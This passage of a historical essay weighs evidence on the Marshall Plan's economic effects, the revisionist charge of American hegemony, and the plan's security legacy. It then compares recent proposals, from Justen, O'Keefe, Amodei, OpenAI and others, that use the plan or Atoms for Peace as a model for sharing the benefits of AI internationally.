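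The best evidence that the aid helped comes from the cotton industry. Knut Borchardt and Christoph Buchheim compared how much cotton German mills spun with how much they imported, and concluded that the mills had used up almost all their stocks by the autumn of 1948. They would hardly have done so without knowing that American deliveries were coming. When the November deliveries were late, newspapers speculated that the industry would break down. Abelshauser later accepted that the aid had solved a real shortage of cotton. Cotton made up 19 percent of West Germany's Marshall Plan aid, but the aid's effect on one industry is weak evidence of its effect on others. Earlier programmes had also been supplying Germany. American and British aid came to $600 million in 1947 and just over $1 billion in 1948, and the Marshall Plan provided $142 million of the 1948 total.

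Berger and Ritschl think historians on both sides have been measuring the wrong thing, because the plan would have been indispensable to Germany even if it had transferred no money. Europe needed German machinery again to buy less from America, but Germany's neighbours feared its strength, and Germans feared that the Allies would go on restricting their industry. The plan bound both Germany and its neighbours. In July 1947 Kennan proposed telling France that it must accept more German production or get no American money for recovery. According to Ritschl, Washington also put claims for reparations and war debts on hold for as long as Germany was divided.

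Berger and Ritschl's main example is the crisis of 1950–51, when German firms rushed to buy raw materials after war broke out in Korea. West Germany's current account, the balance of its trade and other payments with foreign countries, was $323 million in deficit in 1950. Its partners in the European Payments Union (EPU) let it restrict imports for a time, although it had only just promised to open its market. In 1951 West Germany had a surplus of $592 million. Berger and Ritschl take the partners' tolerance as a sign that the plan's institutions had made German promises believable. Hellwig gives more credit to the export boom that the Korean War set off. He notes that unemployment had reached 9.5 percent in 1950 and that the success of Erhard's policy was still in doubt.

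The argument draws on diplomatic records, which show well enough that American officials wanted to revive German industry and pressed France to accept it. It is harder to establish whether businesses invested more because they trusted the new arrangements. The United States was also an occupying power with an army in Germany, and Crafts thought in 1992 that the occupation gave Washington its leverage more than the plan did.

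### Italian provinces and firms

Newer studies compare places and firms within one country rather than whole countries, which allows more comparisons under the same national policy. *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2023) compares Italian provinces that received different amounts of reconstruction money. Provinces that could modernise their infrastructure faster had larger increases in farm output, especially of perishable crops. Their farmers bought more labour-saving machines, more firms entered industry, and employment in industry and services grew more.

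The result for perishable crops makes it more likely that the infrastructure itself was responsible, because faster transport is worth more to peach growers than to wheat growers. It also qualifies De Long and Eichengreen's dismissal of infrastructure, since railways as a whole may have carried as much freight in 1946 as before the war while many provinces still lacked good roads, bridges or water supplies.

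The main weakness is that reconstruction grants tend to go where there is damage to repair, and a damaged province may grow quickly as it recovers, with or without a grant. Comparing provinces also cannot show how much Italy gained as a whole. If a new factory opened in a province with good roads instead of in the one next door, the first province would look like a success even though the country had gained nothing.

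In *It's not about the money* (2024; in print in the *Economic History Review*, 2025), Martinez asked whether the terms on which Italian firms got American machinery mattered more than the amount. He studied three kinds of loan, all repayable.

| Loan | Began | Terms | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-Import Bank | December 1947 | Raw materials or machinery, adapted to what firms needed | Higher long-run profitability |
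| Marshall Plan loans in dollars | December 1948 | American machinery only, strict paperwork, delays of up to a year | None |
| Marshall Plan loans in lire | August 1949 | Quick delivery, wide choice of imports | Largest gains |

Martinez linked lists of borrowers to the yearly balance sheets of Italian firms up to 1968. He matched firms that looked alike beforehand and compared how their results changed after the loans. Firms that borrowed only in dollars did no better than they would have without the loans, because the machines came too late and could not be exchanged for something more useful. Matching can only adjust for differences that appear in the accounts, and well-run firms may have known better which programme to apply to. The loans were also a small part of the plan in Italy, where 86 percent of the aid was grants to the government.

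His result agrees with the older work on one point, that the amount of aid explains less than what came with it, whether that was timely delivery, the training Giorcelli studied in Italian firms, or the rules of a payments union.

### How strong the evidence is for each channel

The estimates below cannot be added together, since some cover a whole economy and others a group of firms.

| Channel | Estimated effect | Strength of the evidence |
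|---|---|---|
| More investment | Income 0.5 to 2 percent higher by 1951 | Good. Several methods agree that the effect was small |
| Coal and raw materials | At most 3 to 3.5 percent of a year's output for coal, and more in industries such as German cotton | Fair. The national figures rest on simple assumptions |
| Infrastructure | Little for national rail traffic, but faster growth in Italian provinces that modernised sooner (Bianchi and Giorcelli) | Good for local effects, weak for national ones |
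| End of hoarding and inflation | One to two points of extra growth in the year after aid worth 2 percent of income, mostly lost later (Eichengreen and Uzan) | Fair for an earlier recovery, weak for the explanation |
| Pressure for market reforms | Possibly the largest effect, but unmeasured (De Long and Eichengreen) | Weak to fair. Governments often complied only in part and might have reformed anyway |
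| Trade through the EPU | A large rise in trade within Europe (Crafts) | Good for trade, weak for how much income the plan itself added |
| Wage restraint | Unmeasured | Weak. Sweden managed it without the plan |
| Germany's return as a supplier | Unmeasured (Berger and Ritschl) | Good for American intentions, weak for the economic effect |
| Management training | Trained Italian firms about 50 percent more productive after 15 years | Good for firms that applied, unknown for others |
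| Loans for machinery | Higher profits when the goods arrived on time (Martinez) | Fair. Firms chose which loans to seek |

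## American exports, influence and the charge of hegemony

The Marshall Plan cost the United States a little over 1 percent of its output each year, according to Crafts. In March 1948 Vandenberg told the Senate that "intelligent American self-interest" justified the expense. Later critics, known as revisionists, also saw self-interest as the motive, and argue that Washington used the aid to secure export markets and dominate Western Europe.

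### The case the Kolkos made

Gabriel and Joyce Kolko put this argument most bluntly in *The Limits of Power* (1972), published during the Vietnam War. They wrote that the aid policy "would have been the same had the USSR not existed". Garrett quotes the line in his survey of the historians, *Faith in the Name of America's Self-Interest* (1990). *Conceiving the Marshall Plan*, a student paper by Bryan, sets out their reasoning. American industry had expanded enormously during the war, and officials remembered the Depression, when almost 13 million people were out of work. France and Britain were cutting all but essential purchases from America because they had no dollars. Washington therefore gave Europeans the dollars to buy what American firms could not otherwise sell. The Kolkos added that the ECA went beyond the needs of American exporters by pressing governments for balanced budgets,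 high profits and low wages, and by trying to make Western Europe a "bastion against the left".

American officials did argue that the domestic economy depended on foreign markets. Trebat (2018), in *The United States, Britain and the Marshall Plan*, quotes Acheson telling Congress in 1944 that another slump like the last one would have far-reaching consequences for the American economic and social system, and that "the important thing is markets". In 1945 Clayton thought that high employment required exports of $10 billion a year, three times the prewar figure. His memorandum of May 1947 warned of lost markets, unemployment and depression if Europe ran out of dollars. Ford (2006), in *The Clayton Theorem*, objects that textbooks rely too heavily on that passage, which he considers untypical of both the memorandum and the 284 pages of State Department papers around it.

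Arguments about markets were also hard to separate from arguments about communism. One witness at the 1948 House hearings said that if police states took over Europe, their officials would do all the buying and selling (transcript in Marshall Foundation 2014). American exporters would then have to band together to bargain with them, he said, and free enterprise in foreign trade would disappear.

### How much the American economy needed the exports

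American exports grew from $3 billion in the late 1930s to $15 billion after the war, but that was still only about 6 percent of output in 1947. By the usual estimate, Europeans spent about 70 percent of the Marshall Plan's money in the United States, so the plan paid for exports worth roughly three-quarters of one percent of American output a year. If each lost dollar of exports had also cost a dollar of spending at home, output without the plan would have been 1.5 percent lower, compared with a fall of more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933.

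In 1947 America also lacked goods rather than buyers. Unemployment was about 4 percent and prices were rising fast. According to the Marshall Foundation's *The Harriman Krug and Nourse Committees* (2014), people asked that summer how much aid the economy could safely provide. When Nourse's committee reported, The Spectator's *News of the Week* took his main finding to be that large exports were unlikely to do serious harm.

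A recession began late in 1948, and unemployment had reached almost 8 percent by October 1949. If Congress had been funding aid mainly so that Europe would absorb surplus American goods, it would have had reason to increase the aid then. Instead, direct appropriations fell from an annual rate of about $4.1 billion to $3.6 billion.

Some American industries gained a good deal. The rule reserving half the cargo for American ships also gave work to American dockers, which Crafts thinks helped win over the unions. Europeans spent more than $400 million of their aid on American tobacco. This did not raise steel output, but smokers badly wanted tobacco and governments could tax it heavily. In testimony reproduced by the Marshall Foundation, apple and pear growers from the Pacific Northwest told the House that they too had lost their foreign markets.

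Other Americans paid for these gains. Time's *Foreign Trade* summarised an official report that found American exports had exceeded imports by $101 billion between 1914 and 1949, with government loans and grants to Europe covering $68 billion of the difference. The report called the grants "unconscious subsidies to American export industries" at the taxpayers' expense. In a short 1947 book, now available as the Mises Institute's *Will Dollars Save the World?*, the conservative journalist Henry Hazlitt had attacked the idea that giving goods away was "good business". A government that only wanted to keep factories busy could have bought the goods and used them at home.

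Farm and shipping interests therefore explain many clauses of the 1948 act better than they explain the act as a whole. The Kolkos' argument about the kind of world economy Washington wanted is stronger. If Europe had dealt with its dollar gap through permanent controls and barter agreements, American firms would have lost access to much of the world's trade for a generation, whatever happened to sales in 1948. The historian Cardwell has since revived this argument. He argues that American leaders fought the Cold War more to preserve an open economic order than to contain the Soviet Union, and that the dollar gap, which the Marshall Plan had not closed, pushed them into rearmament.

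### Oil

The revisionists' best evidence is oil. It was the largest item in the recipients' dollar budgets, and the plan spent about $1.2 billion on it, a tenth of all aid. Three American companies supplied more than 70 percent, and Standard Oil of New Jersey alone supplied nearly half.

Europe had a cheaper source of oil in British and Anglo-Dutch companies, chiefly Anglo-Iranian and Shell, which also sold oil from the Middle East. Horst Mendershausen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated in 1950 that a barrel from an American company cost Britain about four times as many dollars as one from a British or Anglo-Dutch company, because the American companies turned their European earnings into dollars to pay profits, debts and salaries. In 1949 Britain began replacing American-supplied oil with its own. American sales to the Commonwealth were to fall from 13 million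 tons a year to 9 million. Senator Tom Connally of Texas called this an act of hostility, and he and other members of Congress suggested withholding Britain's Marshall aid.

Refineries mattered even more for saving dollars, since crude oil costs less than petrol and diesel. When the OEEC submitted a large refinery programme in 1948, Walter Levy, the ECA's chief oil adviser, sent it back as too ambitious. Some of his colleagues protested that European recovery should come before the interests of oil companies, but the State Department and the military backed Levy. By 1951 the ECA had approved $24 million for refineries, one-fiftieth of what it spent on oil from American companies. The head of its petroleum branch, a former Standard Oil executive, told Congress that without the Marshall Plan the Europeans would have spent more on their own oil industry and very little on American oil.

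Trebat, who relies heavily on the historian David Painter, concludes that the oil programme's main purpose was to secure American dominance in the Middle East. Painter's own account is more balanced. His article *Oil and the Marshall Plan* (1984) describes officials trying to reconcile European recovery with the oil companies' interests. *Oil for Containment* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2009), which summarises his later work, reports that officials also feared a Europe without dollars might turn to the Soviet Union for fuel.

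About three-quarters of the oil came from outside the United States, so the programme was not a way to unload American surpluses. But it helped the companies that held the Saudi concession, whose annual output rose from about 90 million barrels to 278 million in four years. The State Department supported them for strategic reasons, because it thought that if they lost their European customers, they might also lose Saudi Arabia.

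The restrictions slowed European refining less than Levy's opponents feared. Mendershausen reckoned that the ECA would pay no more than 3 percent of the expansion's cost. If $24 million was 3 percent, Europeans were finding nearly $800 million elsewhere. Gross, Melsted and Chachereau, in *Creating the Conditions for Western European Petroculture*, count refinery growth during the plan among the causes of Europe's shift from coal to oil.

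### Who shaped the new Europe

Michael Hogan's *The Marshall Plan* (1987) shifts the argument from exports to institutions. Hogan thinks American officials were trying to remake Europe on the model of the United States after the New Deal, President Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s. They wanted private enterprise, large public grants and a federal structure in which national governments, like American states, would make policy inside a single market. They had to give up much of the federal structure because Britain still saw itself as a world power and France feared Germany. Hogan nevertheless ranks the plan among the most successful American peacetime foreign policies of the century.

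Milward is better known for doubting the plan's economic effects, but he was just as sceptical about its political effects. He called it a "near-complete failure" politically by the end of 1949, since national differences in Europe were as sharp as before. In Ritschl's summary of Milward's account, Europe was a largely protectionist bloc led by France, which had won a contest for influence that the United States had expected to win. Harold van Cleveland, who had helped work out the plan's original figures, agreed with Milward that Europe would have recovered without the money, though more slowly. But he thought the plan was a brilliant political stroke because it convinced Europeans that the United States would try to protect them.

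Milward is largely right that European governments designed the new institutions. Britain stayed out of any customs union, governments kept their vetoes in the European Payments Union (EPU), and the European Coal and Steel Community, which gave a joint authority power over its members' heavy industry, began as a French proposal in May 1950. The Congressional Research Service reports that historians commonly think haggling over the division of aid taught governments the habits they needed for the Coal and Steel Community. This is doubtful, because the haggling had broken down in 1949 and governments used fixed shares afterwards.

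The revival of West Germany fits Milward's account badly. The Monnet Plan would have moved the centre of European heavy industry from the Ruhr to France, and Berger and Ritschl show that France at first strongly opposed German reconstruction. France designed the plan to pool coal and steel with Germany, but proposed it only after American pressure had defeated its preferred policy of holding German industry down.

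The historian John Gimbel explained in 1976 how Marshall Plan money ended a quarrel in Washington over Germany's recovery. The American army wanted Germany to recover quickly so that it could spend less on the occupation, while the State Department wanted to go slowly for the sake of Germany's former victims. The plan provided enough for Germany and its former victims to recover at once, which made German recovery tolerable to its neighbours. Garrett compares this to the Camp David Accords of 1978, when American aid made peace worthwhile for both Egypt and Israel.

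Geir Lundestad, a Norwegian historian, called American power in postwar Western Europe an "empire" by invitation, a phrase he also uses for the years 1945 to 1950 in *The United States and Western Europe since 1945* (2003). That power was real, but Western European governments asked for it and often wanted more than the United States offered. They received only about two-thirds of the money they requested in 1947, and Britain sought an American military commitment before the United States was ready to give one. However, the invitation came from governments, and about a quarter of French voters and a third of Italian voters supported parties that opposed it.

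Benn Steil's *The Marshall Plan: Dawn of the Cold War* (2018) returns the focus to security. *How the West Was Saved* (2018), a review of the book in The American Interest, says the plan may be the most successful thing the United States has done abroad. Steil's own account is darker. As the Turkish site Haber.aero summarises it, reviving western Germany spread fear of German power in both halves of Europe, and that fear helped to produce NATO and the continent's division. The New York Review of Books notes how much the planners in Steil's account feared that the Soviet Union might accept their offer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they wanted customers wherever they could find them.

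### Cases where the motives conflicted

In 1947 the United States needed Europe to recover for the sake of both its prosperity and its security, so the decision to send aid cannot show which mattered more. Decisions in which the two goals conflicted are more useful to study.

| Decision | Exporters and open-market officials would have preferred | Containing the Soviet Union called for | What Washington did |
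|---|---|---|---|
| European quotas on American goods | Ending them quickly | Patience until Europe was stronger | Tolerated them, and helped to finance the EPU, whose members freed trade with one another first |
| Trade with the Soviet bloc | Selling | Restricting | Restricted it, and lost nearly all its exports to the Soviet Union |
| Britain's nationalisation of industry | Resisting it | Keeping an important ally | Made no serious attempt to stop it, according to Crafts |
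| Aid during the recession of 1949 | More | The same | Reduced it |
| European oil refineries | Few | Enough to save dollars | Gave them very little |

Security took priority in most of these conflicts. Oil is the clear exception, though officials saw it as a security question too. Harriman recalled in a Truman Library interview that he had pushed for the payments union over the Treasury's opposition and with little help from the State Department. He hoped trade barriers would fall first within Europe and later across the world. Italy also fits the Kolkos' argument poorly, because the ECA pressed a cautious government there to spend more.

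The terms of American money also softened as fear of the Soviet Union grew. In December 1945 Washington lent Britain $3.75 billion on condition that it end its trade discrimination and let holders of pounds change them into dollars. The attempt failed in the summer of 1947. During the Marshall Plan, as Ritschl points out, the United States set these demands aside for a time and settled for freer trade within Europe. The Cold War was not the only reason for the softer terms, since officials had also learned from the failure. Crafts thinks it inconceivable that Congress would have voted for another programme of this size without the Cold War.

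A revisionist can answer that Washington tolerated European quotas in 1950 to gain an open market in 1960. No single decision could refute that argument, but anyone who makes it must accept that American officials put up with losses to their exporters for years to keep these governments in power. The National Interest's *The New Cold War Debate* describes a later school, associated with the historian John Lewis Gaddis, which rejects the idea that a need to unload surpluses drove American officials and holds that European leaders feared the Soviet Union at least as much as those officials did.

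### Aid, soldiers and the Soviet threat

The United States had more allies after the plan than before it, but Western Europeans also feared the Soviet Union and had American soldiers stationed among them.

The military alliance began with the Europeans. Bevin proposed a Western union in January 1948, and Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence treaty in Brussels on 17 March, before the aid act had passed. They then asked for an American guarantee, since economic aid could not defend them against an attack. The North Atlantic Treaty followed in April 1949. The aid probably made the alliance more necessary by reviving Germany, because France wanted protection from a strong Germany as well as from the Soviet Union.

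The amount of aid a country received is a poor guide to whether it joined NATO. Ireland got about $50 a head, more than Italy, and stayed out. Portugal got about $6 a head and was a founding member. So was Canada, which received no aid and sold goods to the plan. Sweden, Norway and Denmark were similar countries and all took the aid, but Germany had occupied only Norway and Denmark, and only those two joined. These comparisons cover so few countries that they prove little on their own, but they suggest that wartime experience, and old quarrels such as Ireland's with Britain, mattered more than the amount of aid.

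The communist parties of Belgium, France and Italy had lost office before Marshall spoke at Harvard. They kept most of their voters during the plan, although the Congressional Research Service reports the common view that it helped to weaken them. The French party won 28 percent of the vote in November 1946 and about 26 percent in 1951, after three years of aid. In Italy the communists and socialists together rose from 31 percent in 1948 to 35 percent in 1953. Aid did more for the parties in power. The French centre parties faced opposition from both the communists and General de Gaulle's followers, and American money made it easier for them to offer workers something without printing francs. Bryan thinks either a communist or a Gaullist government would have loosened France's ties to Washington.

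The United States sent more troops to Europe as the Marshall Plan was ending. It had fewer than 100,000 in Germany in early 1950. Truman sent four more divisions in 1951, and an American army stayed for decades. Military aid also replaced much of the economic aid, so American money for Europe never stopped suddenly. West Germany, where the army was largest, became one of the most dependable allies, although it had received less aid per head than Britain or France.

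Gratitude for Marshall Plan aid did not make the recipients obedient to Washington. Seven of them sent combat troops to Korea while the aid was still flowing, but they were also answering a United Nations request and feared that Europe might be attacked next. No Marshall Plan country sent combat troops to Vietnam. In August 1954 the French parliament rejected a European army that Washington badly wanted, although the United States had paid for much of France's war in Indochina until it ended that July. De Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated command in 1966 and told American forces to leave, though France remained in the alliance. Lundestad's book devotes one chapter to de Gaulle's challenge and another to disputes over the world beyond Europe.

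One of those disputes was over the Suez Canal, which Britain and France tried to retake by invading Egypt in 1956. Britain, the largest recipient of Marshall aid, went to war without telling Washington. It withdrew after a run on the pound, when the United States refused to help until British troops left.

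## Proposals to use the Marshall Plan as a model for AI

People who want a Marshall Plan for artificial intelligence point out that the United States shared its wealth and gained allies. They hope to repeat this with AI abundance, the large gains in wealth, science and services that advanced AI may bring. They seldom mention later disputes with those allies, such as Suez or the conflicts with de Gaulle. The earliest explicit use of the comparison seems to date from 2024, but someone may have made it sooner, since politicians had already called for Marshall Plans for many other causes. Writers have since used it to argue for buying safety commitments from foreign governments, for spending at home and for competing with China in poorer countries. Several other proposals use similar reasoning but are modelled on a nuclear programme of the 1950s, or name no model.

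### Aid in return for safety commitments

Michel Justen wrote the 2024 essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* during a fellowship in AI governance. Earlier writers had mostly discussed sharing AI's gains as a matter of welfare and equality. Justen also supports sharing for those reasons, but his essay is about what the United States could get in return.

He expects that if AI keeps improving as it has, the companies that build the most advanced systems, and the governments that host them, will gain enormous wealth and power. Other states will want a share. They also control things Washington wants, such as their own AI programmes, their safety laws and parts of the chip supply chain, so they could trade. For example, Washington could let allied governments use a frontier model (one of the most capable) that American companies had kept private, and monitor what they did with it. In return, the allies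 would act at home to keep weaponised AI from spreading.

Justen wants such trades to build a coalition of states that regulate AI for safety, with benefits that make up for the cost of the rules. Justen also wants them to secure an American lead, which would let the leading project slow down for safety work because no competitor was close behind. A rival might receive AI tools useful mainly for defence if it gave up certain dangerous projects and agreed not to steal American models. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, might receive protection and money for continuing to supply them and for supporting tighter export controls.

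Justen gives the Marshall Plan only a few sentences. He credits it with a rapid European recovery, stronger alliances, new markets for American goods, democratic capitalism and the stability of a region that might have started new conflicts. This is a generous reading, since most estimates of the aid's effect on growth are modest and the amount a country received was a poor predictor of whether it became an ally. Justen also leaves out the bilateral agreements, the counterpart funds and the yearly votes in Congress. These would have been useful to him, because much of his essay deals with the problems they raised, such as how to tie a gift to the recipient's conduct and how to make a promise believable.

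### Benefits and power

Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which strengthens the recipient enough to change it. If Washington gives a country a subscription to an American model, the country's hospitals may diagnose patients better, but Washington can end the subscription at any time. If Washington instead hands over the model's weights, the files that make up the trained model, the country can run the model on its own computers for as long as it likes, alter it and use it for military purposes.

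Justen sorts what America could offer into four groups. Gifts in any of them can turn into power-sharing.

| Group | Benefit-sharing | Power-sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Money and resources | Aid to governments or citizens, power grids, disaster insurance | Very large payments that America cannot take back |
| Frontier AI | Monitored use of American models | Model weights, or use without monitoring |
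| National security | Protection in a war, help against terrorism, defences against missiles and bioweapons | Offensive military technology |
| Seats at the table | A place in technical safety work, a chance to add tests for American models | A veto over how America develops and uses its most advanced systems |

Europeans ate the Marshall Plan's wheat within months, but its machine tools and management training, along with the revival of the Ruhr, made Western Europe permanently stronger, and the Economic Cooperation Administration could not take back these gains. American officials accepted this because they wanted a Europe that could support itself and resist the Soviet Union.

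A government that shares AI can control what it gives much more precisely. Justen suggests that Washington could offer a model built only for health care instead of a general one, or a model one to three generations behind the best. It could filter the answers, limit the speed, or lend compute (the chips and data centres that AI needs) for running models but not for training them. If the recipient uses the model through an online service, the giver can also cut off access at any time.

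That control makes sharing AI's benefits safer for the United States but also makes them less valuable to the recipients. Justen's hardest case is China, because benefits alone might not persuade it to stop developing extremely advanced AI if Washington asked it to. Chinese leaders would have to consider that America could break the agreement once it was far ahead and leave them with nothing. At a tense moment, they might attack American data centres first. Justen therefore thinks Washington should be ready to share some power as well as benefits.

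Justen also lists ways to make an American promise more believable. An international body could inspect both sides, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. The parties could move in small, reversible steps. For example, China might at first halt its programme without dismantling it. They could deposit money with a neutral third party and lose it if they cheated. Congress could ratify a treaty, which would partly address the problem Vandenberg had in 1948, when he could offer Europeans only a statement of what one Congress intended. But Justen concedes that none of this may work if one country gets so far ahead that it can break its word without consequences, and he does not offer a solution to that problem.

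Paying states to slow their AI programmes can also backfire, because a state that expects a reward has a reason to speed up first so that it can demand more. French ministers exploited something similar in 1948, when the risk of a communist takeover got them aid that their budget policies did not merit.

*Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power and benefit sharing* (2024) goes further, making the case for sharing the benefits of the most capable systems, and even some power over them, with rival nations and companies. It replies to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicts in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the American government will be running its own project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. The reply disputes his view that superintelligence will inevitably become a weapon and give its country of origin unchallengeable dominance.

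In *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the leaders in AI give up almost all of their lead. Governments delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up. The great powers also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. Nobody stays far enough ahead to win grateful partners as a donor.

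### Spending at home and competing abroad

In *An AI Marshall Plan*, a column for Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2025) recommend four steps based on conversations with scores of chief executives and officials. The first is an American-led "super-alliance" on AI. They imagine Canada, all of Europe, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, much of the Middle East and parts of Africa and South America aligned with the United States against China. The partners would follow American rules on AI and strengthen the supply of ingredients such as rare earth minerals. VandeHei and Allen do not explain what the partners would get in return. They report that many executives were mystified by President Trump's treatment of allies who could have joined.

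They call their second step "a domestic Marshall Plan". They note that the original rebuilt Europe, then discuss the data, chips, energy and infrastructure that America needs to produce AI. They want states to work with AI companies and to redesign job training after high school. They also quote a colleague, Scott Rosenberg, who wants a combination of the Marshall Plan, the GI Bill (which paid for veterans' education) and the New Deal. Rosenberg has in mind foreign aid as well as social programmes at home, but otherwise they use the name to mean little more than a large public effort. The super-alliance is closer to the original than the domestic plan is, but they don't call it a Marshall Plan.

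*Two Gaps America Must Close to Win the AI Race* (Kennedy, 2025) comes closer to Marshall's purpose. Mark Kennedy, who directs the Development Research Institute at New York University, was responding to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He approved of much of it but thought it lacked a strategy for emerging and developing economies. He argued that China's Digital Silk Road was installing cables, data centres and AI platforms in these countries, along with the means of surveillance and censorship, and that these would be very hard to remove later. He proposed a "Digital Marshall Plan", which he called "strategic competition" rather than charity. The United States would help these countries build infrastructure, train their specialists, and supply them with AI for health care, agriculture and protection against climate change. It would also support local languages and protect privacy.

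Like the Marshall Plan's planners in 1947, Kennedy fears that a rival will win countries over if America offers them nothing. But he leaves out the grants. He would finance the infrastructure through partnerships with business and two government bodies, the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, which mostly lend, invest and insure. The Export-Import Bank also lent to Finland after the Finns refused the Marshall Plan, and Kennedy's scheme looks more like those loans than like Marshall aid. A loan may suit a data centre that earns enough to repay it, but it is an awkward way to pay for rural clinics. Kennedy also names no commitments for recipients to sign, so the condition is presumably that they choose American systems over Chinese ones.

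The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) uses the same reasoning without naming the Marshall Plan. It criticises American strategy for courting a few wealthy dictatorships, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, while mostly overlooking countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. If the United States offers these countries nothing tangible, they may pay little attention to complaints about their ties with China.

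### Atoms for Peace as the other precedent

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that America would use its lead in nuclear technology to promote peaceful uses and reduce the dangers. His initiative, Atoms for Peace, helped bring about the IAEA and later limits on nuclear weapons. Some writers on AI find this a closer fit than the Marshall Plan because nuclear technology and advanced AI, unlike Marshall wheat, can be dangerous in the hands of recipients. Justen himself warns that Atoms for Peace may have helped nuclear weapons to spread.

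*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) builds on the nuclear precedent in the most detail. Members of its proposed coalition would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes and to keeping dangerous capabilities away from non-members, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The members that gained most from AI would also commit to sharing the benefits.

Each commitment supports the others. A country that regulates its AI companies strictly may lose business to a country that does not. The shared benefits compensate the stricter country for that loss, and the export controls stop nonmembers from gaining by having looser rules. A member that cheated would risk expulsion and the loss of access to advanced chips. O'Keefe thinks this threat would be effective because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of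 the chip supply chain, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90 percent of the advanced AI chips.

O'Keefe never mentions the Marshall Plan, but he suggests that his scheme could begin as a new version of CoCom, which dates from the same period. The new version would have procedures to restrain its more powerful members, as the original did by requiring unanimity. O'Keefe also wants poorer members "in the driver's seat" when the group decides what the benefits should be, because some of them feel that the IAEA's programmes fell short of their promises. They might choose cheaper access to models, help in adapting them, computing capacity or cash. Marshall made Europe a similar offer at Harvard, but Clayton then narrowed it by telling the delegates in Paris what their plan had to include.

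O'Keefe's proposal lacks the Marshall Plan's end date. Congress meant to stop paying by mid-1952, when it expected Europe to be able to earn its own dollars. O'Keefe's benefits reward states for accepting rules, so they would have to last as long as the rules do. He also worries that a member could collect chips or model weights, leave the agreement and build what it forbids. The Marshall Plan could survive a recipient later pursuing independent policies, as France did, but O'Keefe's scheme might not. He says nobody yet knows how to design benefits that help a recipient and remain safe if it defects.

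Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also cited Atoms for Peace. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, block its adversaries' access to chips and gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries if they supported its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually its worst adversaries would be so isolated that they would accept the same bargain and stop competing.

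Amodei set out the coalition's terms in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and this time cited neither programme as a model. Members would freely share chips and chip-making equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules and their approval of new drugs, and defend one another with AI. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit others that were ready to meet its standards. Amodei wants it to become steadily more attractive to join and less attractive to stay out.

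This scheme looks the most like Western Europe around 1950, with freer trade inside the group and an embargo on rivals outside it. But the American planners kept economic cooperation separate from mutual defence, so a country could belong to the OEEC without joining NATO, as Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland did. Amodei puts economic benefits and mutual defence in one package, which a neutral state would have trouble accepting. Marshall also said his policy was directed against no country, and he left open the possibility of Soviet participation. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but he designs the coalition from the start to contain and outcompete repressive governments. His company, Anthropic, would also gain commercially from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors.

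Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethics or politics. He adds that some of its supporters privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China", terms unlikely to appeal to the countries it is supposed to attract. Justen, who favours an American lead, sees a related danger that a project created to win may build new models faster than its safety work can keep up.

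### OpenAI's offer to governments

OpenAI, which had been looking for a historical model for some time, has made one of the most concrete offers. In April 2024 Chris Lehane, its vice president of public works, chose the New Deal because it had built America's physical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane says AI is "critical infrastructure"* (2024). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Proposes US-Led Global Alliance to Build AI Infrastructure* reports that in November the company proposed an AI alliance between the United States and its neighbours that would later include allies elsewhere.

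In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme it would run in coordination with the American government. It offered to help governments build data centres on their own soil, to provide citizens with a version of ChatGPT in their own language, and to start a fund for local start-ups using both local money and its own. It described this as "democratic AI", an alternative to authoritarian AI, and aimed for ten projects in the first phase. Partner countries would also invest in Stargate, the company's project to build data centres, which had begun as a $500 billion investment in the United States.

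In 1948 capital went from America to Europe, while under this offer some of it would go the other way. An American partner would help build something useful in the recipient's country, as the ECA did, but the recipient would pay for much of it. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that foreign expansion would be one key to making OpenAI's huge investments pay off. A month later, in OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), Lehane compared the strategy to the way America and Europe had together built the world's "financial rails". The comparison suits OpenAI, which hopes to earn money from what passes over its network.

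Private spending on AI is larger, relative to the economy, than the Marshall Plan was. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated in June that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or some 2 percent of American output. The Marshall Plan took a little over 1 percent a year. In May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States. Carnegie warned that many traditional American allies risked being left behind.

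The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Giver | Gift | Price | Precedent cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justen | US government | Aid, model access, protection, seats at the table | Safety commitments, or giving up some AI development | Marshall Plan |
| VandeHei and Allen's alliance | United States | None stated | Following American AI rules, supplying minerals | None, since they use the Marshall name for spending at home |
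| Kennedy | US government lenders, universities and companies | Finance, training, AI for public services | None stated | Marshall Plan |
| O'Keefe | States that gain most from AI | Model access, computing capacity, cash | Safety regulation and export controls | Atoms for Peace, the IAEA, CoCom |
| Amodei, 2024 | Coalition of democracies | The benefits of powerful AI | Support for the coalition, and from rivals an end to competing | Atoms for Peace |
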